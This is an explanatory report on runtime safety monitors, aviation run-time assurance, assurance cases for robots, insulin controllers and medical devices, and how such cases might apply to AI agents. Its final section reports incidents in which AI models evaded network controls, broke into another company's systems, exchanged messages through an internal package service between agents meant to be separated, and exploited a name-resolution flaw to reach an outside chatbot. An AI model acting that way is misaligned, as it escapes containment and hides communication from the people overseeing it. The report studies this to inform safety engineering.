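The manufacturer could require three alarms in a row before the robot stops. If the checks were independent, false alarms would meet this requirement only about once in 28 hours of operation, or every two weeks. But images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so one false alarm is likely to be followed by others. The rule also adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time, so a base moving at 1 metre per second would need 0.65 metres to stop instead of 0.45.

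Raising the alarm threshold also reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more of the truly unusual images. An unfamiliar image isn't necessarily dangerous. New curtains may trigger the alarm even though the network handles them well. The dark dressing gown, however, may not trigger it if the training recordings included dark clothes and the network learned the wrong response to them.

### Tests on robots

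Several recent experiments measure how well monitors work with learned robot controllers. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) added a barrier function to a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. This monitor encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and an object the arm must not touch in a sixth, then adjusts each command to keep the arm's ellipsoids away from the object's. It tracks the object by camera and takes about 2 milliseconds per command.

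In simulation, the network disturbed the object in 65.6 per cent of runs without the monitor and 27.3 per cent with it. It completed its task in 62.9 per cent of runs without the monitor and 61.4 per cent with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On a real arm, the monitor reduced the number of runs with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, while the number of completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

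This is a large improvement, but the remaining collision rate would be unacceptable around people. Poor vision explains only part of that rate. In the condition where the object moved 30 centimetres away, the monitor reduced collisions from 46.0 to 22.4 per cent using the cameras, and to 18.4 per cent when Agarwal supplied the object's exact shape and position. The monitor doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the arm's links move. When no command satisfies the barrier condition, it executes the network's original command, so the home robot would have no protection from the monitor in the worst situations.

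The success rate was nearly unchanged, but in a separate test with stationary objects, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the object but failed its task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent. *VLPSA* (2026), which covers the robot's whole body, reports a similar trade-off. Its filter produced a third as many collisions as another filter, but some runs failed because it steered the arm off its path and the network couldn't recover.

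*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) makes the controller itself easier to verify. A large network interprets the camera image and the instruction, then sends a short list of numbers to a small network, which also reads distances from a laser scanner and chooses the movement. The small network has only two layers of 32 units, so software can identify, with a stated statistical confidence, large regions of its inputs where the network chooses no unsafe movement, whatever the large network sends. A shield checks the movements chosen for inputs outside those regions.

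With the shield, the system broke no safety rules in any of three simulated settings, and its performance fell only slightly. Corsi and colleagues then ran the indoor version on a real mobile robot without retraining it. But the robot's scanner limits what the shield can prevent. The scanner's 11 beams cover 180 degrees, so if they are evenly spaced, they are about 31 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, and a walking stick could stand undetected between two of them.

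### A test on simulated diabetes patients

A medical experiment shows how much the choice of fallback matters. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained networks to recommend insulin doses and meals. They trained each network on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others. With one common training method, glucose was in the target range 85 per cent of the time for the training patients and 75 per cent for the new ones, averaged over several types of diabetes.

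They then added two different monitors. One applied fixed rules, blocking insulin when glucose was low or the body still had too much insulin to absorb. The other used a second neural network to forecast glucose for up to two hours after each possible action, and steered the controller away from actions with dangerous forecasts. The results for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using the same training method, were:

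| Measure (per cent) | No monitor | Fixed rules | Learned forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in target range | 78.7 | 73.2 | 85.8 |
| Low-glucose events | 13.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| High-glucose events | 2.0 | 14.2 | 2.4 |

The fixed rules prevented about three-quarters of the low-glucose events. But without insulin the patients' glucose rose, and the overall result was worse than with no monitor. A manufacturer that counted only low-glucose events would have missed this.

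The learned forecast avoided the trade-off, but it is harder to trust than a fixed rule. The monitor treats a glucose forecast below 80 milligrams per decilitre as dangerous, 10 above the threshold for low glucose. The monitor's guarantee holds only if the forecast rarely exceeds the true value by more than 10. In one test, the forecast's average error for children with type 1 diabetes was about 30. Kwon and colleagues also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. They tested the system only in simulation.

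Neither monitor could make up for a bad controller, because a monitor can discourage the network's worst outputs but can't supply good ones. One training method produced a network that kept glucose in range only 34.6 per cent of the time, and the learned forecast raised this to 34.9 per cent.

### Errors a monitor shares or cannot see

A monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the controller. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the network's attention, meaning the parts of the image that most influence its output, to identify the object the robot is trying to pick up. The filter then removes that object from its list of obstacles, since the robot has to touch it. This saves a lot of computation, but if the network mistook a child's hand for the toy it was meant to fetch, the filter would stop treating the hand as an obstacle.

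Separate sensors help, as with the force limiter's sensor in the grip. A monitor that learns from camera images has the same difficulties with vision as any other network. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), learned filters protected the robot more reliably when they received the true positions of obstacles, which aren't available in real homes, than when they had to infer them from images. If a learned monitor performs a safety function in a machine sold in the EU, the manufacturer may need a notified body to assess it.

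Some hazards have no sensor that detects them directly. For example, the home robot cannot measure whether the woman feels dizzy or intends to stand. The manufacturer could put pressure sensors in the chair and allow the arm to pull only after her weight has moved onto her feet. This would prevent many early pulls, but she may also shift her weight when she reaches for a cup. The monitor enforces a pressure limit, which is only a substitute for checking whether she is ready to stand.

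### When there is no safe stop

The stopping example works because a wheeled robot that has stopped is usually safe. Many other systems can't be made safe by stopping. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circling path as its fallback, and a safe orbit as the fallback for a spacecraft. Engineers can calculate that either vehicle will remain safe if it stays on that path.

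The home robot has a comparable safe state at each end of the lift, when the woman is sitting firmly in her chair and when she is standing steadily with her own support. If the monitor intervenes halfway up, the fallback has to take her to one of them. Early in the lift, it can lower her if the chair hasn't moved, the motors have power and she keeps holding the grip. When she is nearly upright, finishing the lift may be safer. But then the fallback has to lift a frail person who may stiffen, lean or let go, which is the task that was too difficult for a simple program, so it loses the simplicity that made the Simplex fallback easy to verify.

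A look-ahead monitor has the same problem. To determine whether lowering will work, it must predict how the woman will move over the next few seconds, and nobody has a validated model of that movement.

The manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by checking more before the lift begins, when stopping is still safe. The monitor could block the lift unless the battery has enough charge to lower the woman fully, the chair is directly behind her and its wheels are locked. It could also make the robot pause after lifting her a few centimetres, so that any bad reaction occurs while she can still drop back safely. With these precautions, the robot would need a fallback halfway up less often, but it would still need one.

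Stopping an insulin pump can also be dangerous, though the danger develops more slowly. Stopping is the right response to falling glucose, and Control-IQ suspends background insulin when this happens. But the pump can't stay off, because a person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin for several hours may develop ketoacidosis. A sensible fallback is to sound an alarm and deliver the background rate that the patient's doctor has set.

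The FDA's closed-loop guidance defines a fallback mode, which the device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault, according to the definition quoted by the regulatory consultancy RegDesk. This covers a broken glucose sensor. If a network calculates a bad dose from a correct reading, the device has no fault to detect, so the manufacturer needs a separate dose limit to trigger the fallback.

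### The aviation standard for monitors

The most explicit standard for this design comes from aviation. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), covers drones with functions, including machine learning, that their makers can't certify by conventional means. NASA had developed the approach in experiments with small drones, and after the US Federal Aviation Administration took an interest, ASTM set up a working group to capture it in a standard.

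F3269 allows run-time assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance", the usual process of showing before flight that each component is safe enough. The learned function can stay unverified if four other parts are trustworthy. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a recovery function provides the fallback, and a switch selects which output reaches the aircraft. A human may serve as the recovery function. One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with an automatic backup first and the pilot as a second backup.

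In exchange, the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same level of assurance that the learned function would otherwise have needed for its role, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, who took part in the standard's revision. If a failure of the autopilot could destroy the aircraft, the manufacturer has to develop the monitor to the highest level. Under all conditions in which the learned function may operate, there must also be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for some conditions, the manufacturer has to develop it or forbid operation under those conditions.

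F3269 doesn't apply to home robots, but its coverage rule is a useful test for them. The driving base easily meets the rule, with a laser scanner as the monitor and braking as the recovery function. The lift fails because no monitor reliably detects a moderate pull at the wrong moment, and no verified fallback exists for a woman who is nearly upright. Under this rule, the manufacturer would have to restrict the robot to places where a person can take over, such as a clinic, where the physiotherapist holding the safety belt could be both monitor and recovery function.

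Experts differ somewhat on how far a monitor can replace other assurance. F3269 describes an alternative to conventional assurance, whereas Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system and not replace all confidence in the primary controller. The 2017 edition of F3269 cautioned that repeated recoveries in one flight may indicate that the complex function isn't performing properly. It also urged manufacturers to minimise false triggers, because these undermine users' confidence.

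### What robot and medical rules give credit for

The rules for robots and medical devices recognise monitors less systematically. Under ISO 13482, a manufacturer can claim a performance level for a monitor's equipment, but the level doesn't show whether the monitor checks for the right thing. Under IEC 62304, a monitor on separate hardware can lower the safety class of the software it guards.

The FDA refers manufacturers of closed-loop devices to IEC 60601-1-10, a separate standard for closed-loop controllers. A dose limit reduces the risk, but the special controls for automated insulin controllers require clinical data regardless of which monitors the device has. This requirement is reasonable because a monitor may keep a patient out of danger without showing that the treatment helps.

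F3269 is meant to let a manufacturer improve the learned function after certification with little further approval, because the aircraft's safety depends on the unchanged monitor. The home robot's manufacturer could make the same argument for a new driving network if the scanner and brakes stayed the same. The hip robot's manufacturer couldn't make it for a new lifting network, because the force limiter never protected patients from early pulls. Each new version of that network therefore has to be tested again in lifts with patients.

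## Assurance cases for robots and medical devices

By the time the home robot is ready for sale, its manufacturer has failure rates for the force limiter, records of how its engineers developed the software, results from test lifts and a procedure for updates. No single item shows that the robot is safe to use. An assurance case is a written argument that connects such evidence to that conclusion, for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when it deals only with safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

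### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the arm never pulls on the grip with more than 150 newtons". Evidence is the information that supports the claim, in this case the tests at 149 and 151 newtons and the failure rates of the limiter's parts. The argument is the reasoning for why this evidence is enough. An engineer can learn a lot from two tests of a limiter with one threshold, but would learn almost nothing about the lifting network that way.

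In an assurance case, context defines the terms of a claim, including which version of the robot, which chairs and which users it covers. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, such as that the user keeps hold of the grip.

A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recorded pull of 170 newtons. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, if the engineers tested the limiter in a warm laboratory and its sensor reads low in a cold hallway, the test results don't support the claim for that hallway. Reviewers can easily miss this kind of defeater because nothing in the test report is wrong.

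Engineers often draw large assurance cases as diagrams. In the most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, rectangles contain claims, circles refer to evidence, and arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it. A small diamond under a claim means that the claim still needs support.

### Checklists and technical files

An assessor with a checklist confirms that the manufacturer has met each clause of a standard, but the reasons this should make the product safe are left unstated. Rushby, in *Safety Cases for Certification*, notes that standards usually define only the evidence and leave the claims and arguments implicit. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the people who write a standard in effect construct a safety case for a whole class of systems, but generally don't record it.

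A standard is based on an unwritten argument that a product meeting its requirements is acceptably safe. A manufacturer can rely on that argument if its product resembles the ones the committee had in mind. The argument is weaker for a neural network because the code reviews in IEC 62304 reveal little about the network's behaviour, but a manufacturer cannot tell this from a checklist of requirements.

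A technical file is the set of documents that a manufacturer keeps for the authorities. The home robot's file might contain a good report on the force limiter and another on the network, with neither describing a fallback for a lift interrupted when the woman is nearly upright. An engineer writing an assurance case would have to state a claim about interrupted lifts, and would then find no evidence to support it.

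ISO 13482, IEC 62304 and the Machinery Regulation all require a risk assessment or risk management, but none requires an assurance case. The FDA recommends one for infusion pumps. Other industries use assurance cases more widely, and *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste that recommend them. For autonomous machinery, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a voluntary German application rule.

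### The FDA's infusion pump guidance

The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), still listed as final guidance, is the main medical precedent for assurance cases. Infusion pumps deliver drugs and other fluids into patients at a controlled rate. The FDA had found problems in pumps from many manufacturers, including software errors, confusing controls, broken parts and failed alarms. Some manufacturers had reported the cause of a problem as "unknown", but later analysis linked many of these problems to design errors that the manufacturers could have corrected during development.

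FDA published a draft in April 2010. According to its *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), the agency completed a beta test of assurance cases before writing the final version.

The guidance names four broad hazards (delivery errors, the wrong substance, contamination and physical injury) and lists dozens of possible causes. Some of these can occur without any part breaking. For example, someone may place the pump so far above the patient that the drug flows in by gravity, or the pump may show warnings so often that the user ignores them. In its assurance case, the manufacturer should show that it has dealt with the causes of each hazard for the people and conditions the pump is meant for, and that each safeguard works in the final design.

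The FDA also recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the hazard analysis is complete, because a manufacturer that controls every hazard it lists can still hurt someone through one it never thought of. The agency's reviewers compare the arguments with reports from pumps already on the market, which gives them a source of defeaters that the manufacturer did not choose.

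It is unclear whether assurance cases have made infusion pumps safer. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* lists the guidance among the agency's accomplishments, but publishing it doesn't show that it prevented injuries. Even if injuries had fallen after 2014, it would be difficult to attribute the decline to assurance cases, because the same guidance also covers performance tests, inspections before clearance and surveillance after sale.

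### Methods for learned components

The pump guidance predates most learned controllers in medicine. Researchers at the University of York have since developed a method for them, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with an argument pattern that developers complete with their own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and lists 34 pieces of evidence.

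| AMLAS stage | Evidence it produces | Possible content for the lifting network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements that the network has to meet, with descriptions of the system and its surroundings | The network must not pull before the user is ready; the limiter deals with pulls above 150 newtons |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable versions of those requirements, and a check that they mean the same thing | Early pulls in no more than one lift in 2,000, across a listed range of lighting, clothing and chairs |
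| 3. Data | Data requirements, separate data sets for development, internal tests and verification, and a log of how the team produced them | Enough recordings of short users, dark clothes and evening light |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Reasons for the choice of network and scoring rule |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers have not used, and mathematical proofs where feasible | Difficult cases, such as a dark dressing gown in a dark armchair |
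| 6. Deployment | Results of tests with the model installed in the whole system | Lifts with the finished robot, including some with a slow camera |

A team can most easily lose the meaning of a safety requirement in the step from stage 1 to stage 2. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. Its detector must locate a sign correctly in 95 per cent of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, make false detections in less than 1 per cent of frames, and limit errors in position to 1.2 metres. The paper then translates all three requirements into a minimum of 0.90 on a single score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and errors in location.

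A car films each sign in many frames, so it can tolerate an occasional miss. But if the 95 per cent is an average over all signs, a detector that misses one sign in 20 in every frame could also meet it. The combined score creates a similar risk, because having few false detections can make up for too many missed signs. Paterson and colleagues therefore require developers to show that a model with an adequate score also meets the original three requirements. The home robot's manufacturer would need the same check for its average of one early pull in 2,000 lifts.

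AMLAS covers only the learned component, and it was written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they go into use. The lifting network also learned by trial and error in simulation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the AMLAS stages to that kind of training, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle.

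York's companion guidance, Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers the whole system in its surroundings. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS. SACE's eight stages would cover questions such as what the robot should do if the chair slides, and would supply the safety requirements that AMLAS starts from. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as suitable for complex but known settings.

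UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products, written mainly with driverless vehicles in mind and first published in 2020 by UL, an American safety organisation. It requires a safety case and independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for road tests, but lists many topics that the manufacturer has to consider in its case. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken while the product is in use that show when a claim in the case may no longer be true. For the home robot, one indicator could be the number of early pulls per 10,000 lifts, with a threshold at which the manufacturer has to reopen the case.

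### A learned adviser for sepsis

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS principles to the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The program learned from hospital records what doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure to give. It only advises, and its developers built it as a proof of concept.

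The team defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. It then compared the program's recommendations with what doctors had done at 984,269 points in the records. Doctors had made one of these decisions 21,489 times, and the program would have done so 20,079 times. After the team retrained the program with a penalty for such decisions, it would have made them 18,929 times, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors did.

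This is a good example of a safety analysis changing a design, but it has an obvious undercutting defeater as evidence of safety. Doctors gave little or no treatment at 54 per cent of the points where blood pressure was very low, and Festor and colleagues suggest that some may have deliberately tolerated the low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If many of those decisions were reasonable, avoiding them is not necessarily safer. The records also can't show what would have happened to patients if they had received the program's doses. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

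### A small case for the home robot

Suppose the manufacturer of the home robot wants to claim that the robot does not injure a user rising from a chair in a home that fits a given description. That description is the context of the claim, and it specifies a firm chair above a certain height, a user who can bear part of her own weight, and no child nearby when the lift begins.

No one can show that a robot will never injure anyone, so the manufacturer has to define "does not injure". Suppose it chooses no more than one injury per million assisted rises. If 10,000 robots each assist ten rises a day, that limit allows about 36 injuries a year. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how often the same people hurt themselves when they get up without the robot.

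Four claims support the top one. The injury rates below are invented, but they follow from the earlier examples where possible.

| Claim | Main evidence | Injuries per million rises | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force: the arm never pulls harder than 150 newtons, and this force is safe for the user | Limiter tests, failure rates, injury data | Under 0.02 | A frail shoulder that 120 newtons can injure |
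| Stopping: after an interruption, the robot brings the user safely to sitting or standing | Tests of interrupted lifts | 0.5 | A chair that has moved, or a user who lets go |
| Learned behaviour: in tested conditions, the network pulls early in no more than one lift in 2,000 | Test lifts with a sample of users and homes | 2 | Homes darker than the test homes, or a group of users with a much higher rate |
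| Updates: every installed version still meets the other three claims | Repeated tests and staged release | Included in the other rows | Comparison with only the previous version, or learning that changes the network at home |

The force figure assumes one rise per 0.2 hours of operation and a limiter at performance level e, which has less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. If the robot checks the limiter before each rise, the limiter will fail between checks less than once in 50 million rises. Even if every failure injured someone, that would be fewer than 0.02 injuries per million rises.

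For stopping, suppose something interrupts one lift in 20,000 halfway up, and one interruption in 100 ends in an injury. For learned behaviour, suppose one early pull in 50 makes the user fall and one fall in five injures her:

1/2,000 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 1/500,000, or 2 per million

The total is about 2.5 injuries per million rises, so the top claim is false on these figures and the manufacturer shouldn't sell the robot yet. About four-fifths of the risk comes from the network's timing. A more reliable force limiter would make almost no difference, although the manufacturer has the best evidence for that part.

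The manufacturer could add pressure sensors to the chair that block four out of five early pulls. The figure for learned behaviour then falls to 0.4 and the total to about 0.9, which just meets the target. But more than half of the remaining risk comes from interrupted lifts. By the rule of three, the manufacturer needs 300 interrupted lifts without an injury to support its figure of one in 100. It can't ethically interrupt 300 lifts of frail people to find out. It could test healthy volunteers in safety harnesses, but they may not stiffen or let go as frail people do, and that doubt is an undercutting defeater for the whole test.

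The assumptions that link the claims matter as much as the tests. If one early pull in ten caused a fall, instead of one in 50, the timing risk would go back up from 0.4 to 2 per million even with the sensors. Similarly, if many buyers used the robot with low, soft sofas, the evidence about timing and stopping would not apply to those buyers, even though every test result would still look correct.

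The claim about updates covers no additional types of injury, because a bad update causes harm through faults in force, stopping or timing. The claim is needed to establish whether the other evidence still applies to the robot in the home after an update.

### Arguing for the answer you want

A manufacturer writes an assurance case to sell a product, so its engineers have a reason to look for evidence that supports the top claim and to stop once they have enough. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is the best-known critique of the method. Hawkins summarises Leveson's main objections as confirmation bias, cases written after the design is finished, and cases that become paperwork. Chris Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free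 of confirmation bias.

The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

People draw different lessons from his review. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident because they had created a "culture of paper safety". But Haddon-Cave also concluded, in a passage that Hawkins quotes, that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. On that view, the Nimrod's case failed because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe and did not investigate whether it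 was. This is a fair defence of the method in principle, but if the method works only when cases are prepared carefully, it needs some way to detect careless work.

One remedy is a reviewer with no stake in the conclusion. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson replies to Leveson that British and Australian offshore regulators strongly emphasize rigorous challenge for this reason. He helped develop both regimes, so he is not neutral, but he is probably right that a case is much more useful when a competent regulator tries to find flaws in it. The home robot might have no such reviewer before it goes on sale in the EU, unless its learned software performs a safety function.

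Hawkins wants authors to stop after adding each layer of claims and write down its defeaters, which are the things that could make it wrong. They can then answer each defeater, change the design or the argument, add evidence that increases confidence, rely on a check during operation, or monitor for signs of trouble. In his example of an insulin pump, the hazard log lists dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, so the authors have to add that hazard. He recommends keeping answered defeaters in the case so that readers can see what the authors considered.

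This makes bias easier to spot, but engineers who have never thought of a soft sofa won't list it as a defeater. So Hawkins's method still includes an independent review.

Authors can also state how confident they are in an assurance case. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence from four perspectives: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how well the case withstands challenges, and which risks remain. If the robot's manufacturer is 95 per cent confident in each of its four claims and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 81 per cent confident that all four are true. But the 95 per cent may be little more than an engineer's impression, and the same optimism that distorts an argument can distort that figure.

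### Do assurance cases improve safety?

There is very little evidence for or against the value of assurance cases, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it poor in *Safety Cases*. They found that the main review of the subject relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which people assessed their own practice, and that reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. All three work at York, where much of the research on assurance cases comes from, and Habli and Hawkins helped to write AMLAS, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

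The dispute over offshore oil shows how hard it is to tell whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data don't support her. He also concedes that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases. He cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. But the review collected perceived benefits and disadvantages, and opinions about safety culture and cost were mixed.

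A controlled trial would be expensive, since a company would have to develop the same product twice, once with an assurance case and once without. Habli and colleagues argue that researchers should instead study how cases change engineers' decisions, and compare their findings with rival explanations, including unfavourable ones. They also stress that assurance cases should be compared with other uses of the same money. The home robot's manufacturer might prevent more injuries by paying for another thousand test lifts than by paying for a longer argument about the lifts it has already done.

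## General-purpose AI agents: intended use, hazards and test evidence

AI developers have also begun to use safety cases, but for products without a single stated use. They turn general-purpose models, mostly large language models, into agents by adding tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. A device manufacturer states a use, lists the hazards of that use and collects test evidence for it. Whether a developer can do the same for an agent depends mostly on how tightly the agent's task is restricted.

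### What AI developers mean by a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A case would contain objectives that the system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. These parts correspond closely to the claims, arguments, evidence and context in a device's assurance case. A developer could use the case to decide whether to release a model, and a regulator to check compliance.

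According to the proposal, the central argument would change as models improved. Developers of 2024 models could rely on the arguments implicit in their existing safety policies, typically that tests had found no dangerous capability. For more capable models, they could argue that safeguards were effective, or that the model would not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe.

Each of these arguments has a counterpart in the home robot. A model without a dangerous capability is like a motor too weak to injure a shoulder, and safeguards around a model are like the force limiter. The argument that a capable model will not misuse its abilities is like the claim that the lifting network does not pull at the wrong moment. That claim had the weakest evidence in the robot's case, and developers have to rely more on the similar argument about AI models as the models improve.

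OpenAI later extended the idea from release to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two months later, describes the safeguards OpenAI uses from training to release, including limits on what a model can access and monitoring of its actions.

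A Japanese news summary of the November document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes three stages of model use. Models begin in isolated research systems, then OpenAI's staff use them for real work, and finally the public gets access. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review evaluates both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the release.

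The device rules focus on the product as sold because a robot on a test bench can hurt only the people near it, but a general-purpose model can do damage elsewhere before anyone sells it. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

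Sources disagree about how much of the device method can transfer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that an explicit argument helps developers and outsiders find gaps in a risk assessment, and that the method is flexible enough to remain usable as technology changes rapidly. OpenAI supports the aim but doubts that developers can easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour.

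Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers' safety cases depart significantly from the basic methods of safety engineering, which makes the cases less effective. On this view, developers use the term "safety case" and the diagrams that go with it, but do too little of the underlying safety engineering.

Both criticisms seem fair. An aircraft engineer may have decades of failure data on one type of valve, whereas an AI developer may replace its whole model within months. But a developer can write down who could be hurt, and how, without failure data. More rigour also would not guarantee fewer accidents, since Habli and two colleagues called the evidence for safety cases poor even in the industries that have used them longest.

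### One workflow or any task

Two agents that deal with hip patients after they leave hospital might use the same model. One is a clinic's booking agent, which offers patients available physiotherapy appointments and enters their choices in a calendar. The other is a general assistant that runs on a patient's own computer, with access to her email, browser and bank card, and she tells it to arrange everything she needs for her recovery.

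| | Booking agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Arrange physiotherapy appointments | Whatever the user asks for |
| What it can reach | One patient list, one calendar, messages to patients on the list | Any website, anyone with an email address, the user's bank account |
| Foreseeable misuse | Patients ask it for medical advice | Most harmful things a person can do with a computer |
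| Source of realistic tests | The clinic's past bookings and messages | No agreed sample of tasks |

The booking agent has a rough equivalent of the "defined task and movement space" that the EU Machinery Regulation requires for self-evolving machines. Its movement space is the data it can read, the records it can change and the people it can contact. The clinic can enforce these limits with an ordinary program that rejects any attempt to write to another calendar, whatever the model outputs.

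Merely instructing the model to discuss only appointments is much weaker. The model has to interpret the instruction, so the same misjudgement that takes it off task can also defeat the limit. The home robot had this problem when its stop-zone software got the woman's position from the network that steered the arm.

The developer of a general-purpose assistant could state an intended use such as "helping people with everyday tasks". Like "help in the home" for a robot, this would exclude almost nothing, so the risk assessment would have to cover nearly everything people do online.

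A short list of permissions can understate what an AI agent can do. An engineer can calculate how far a robot's arm reaches from the lengths of its parts, but what an agent can do with a software tool depends on everything connected to that tool. In the July incident, OpenAI's models had access to an internal service for fetching software packages. They reached the internet through it, and they wrote files to it to exchange messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. In September, another agent found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot.

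The clinic therefore has to test the limits it writes down. It can do this for one calendar and one message service. OpenAI does it on a larger scale by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research systems.

OpenAI's three stages are a partial substitute for intended use. They specify where a model runs and who uses it, but much less about what it does. This is enough for a claim such as "no model in research can reach the internet". A claim about staff use also needs to cover the tasks that staff give the model, because at that stage it can reach the internet and OpenAI's internal messages and source code. At public release, the number and variety of users, tasks and settings all grow.

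A claim that patients get safe answers about their appointments has to come from the clinic or the company that built the booking agent. The model's developer can supply test results but doesn't know what the clinic's patients write. For the clinic, the model is much like pretrained weights that a robot manufacturer downloads without a list of known errors.

Defining an intended use works for an agent if someone chooses a narrow task and something outside the model enforces the limits. It fails for an open-ended agent because the stated use does not identify a particular set of users, tasks and conditions. This leaves the hazard analysis and the tests without a clear starting point.

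### Harms that pass through other people

Suppose a patient replies to the booking agent, "My leg is swollen and hot, can we make it Friday?" The agent books Friday. But a swollen, hot leg after a hip operation can be a sign of a blood clot, and a nurse should call her today. This is a functional insufficiency because no part of the software has broken.

The clinic can estimate this risk in the same way as the risk of an early pull. Say that one reply in 500 mentions an urgent symptom, the agent fails to pass on one in 50 of these, and one missed symptom in 20 leads to serious harm:

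1/500 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/500,000 replies

The clinic can count how often urgent symptoms appear in old messages, test how often the agent misses them, and ask doctors how often a delay does serious harm. It can then add a simple program that sends a nurse any message containing words such as "swollen". The clinic would have to do this without ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on machine learning risks in medical devices but excludes large language models.

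Suppose a patient asks a general-purpose assistant every few days whether her pain is normal. Each reassuring answer is reasonable on its own, but after two months she has still not called her doctor. She might come to no harm, recover more slowly or die of an infection. The probability of harm from the assistant depends on what she would have done without it, which nobody observed. An engineer may find no single wrong answer to count as the failure.

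Lee's point that a robot and a person continually change each other's behaviour applies even more strongly to general-purpose agents. A lift takes a few seconds in one chair, but a conversation with an assistant can continue for months and affect relatives, employers and strangers who have never used the assistant.

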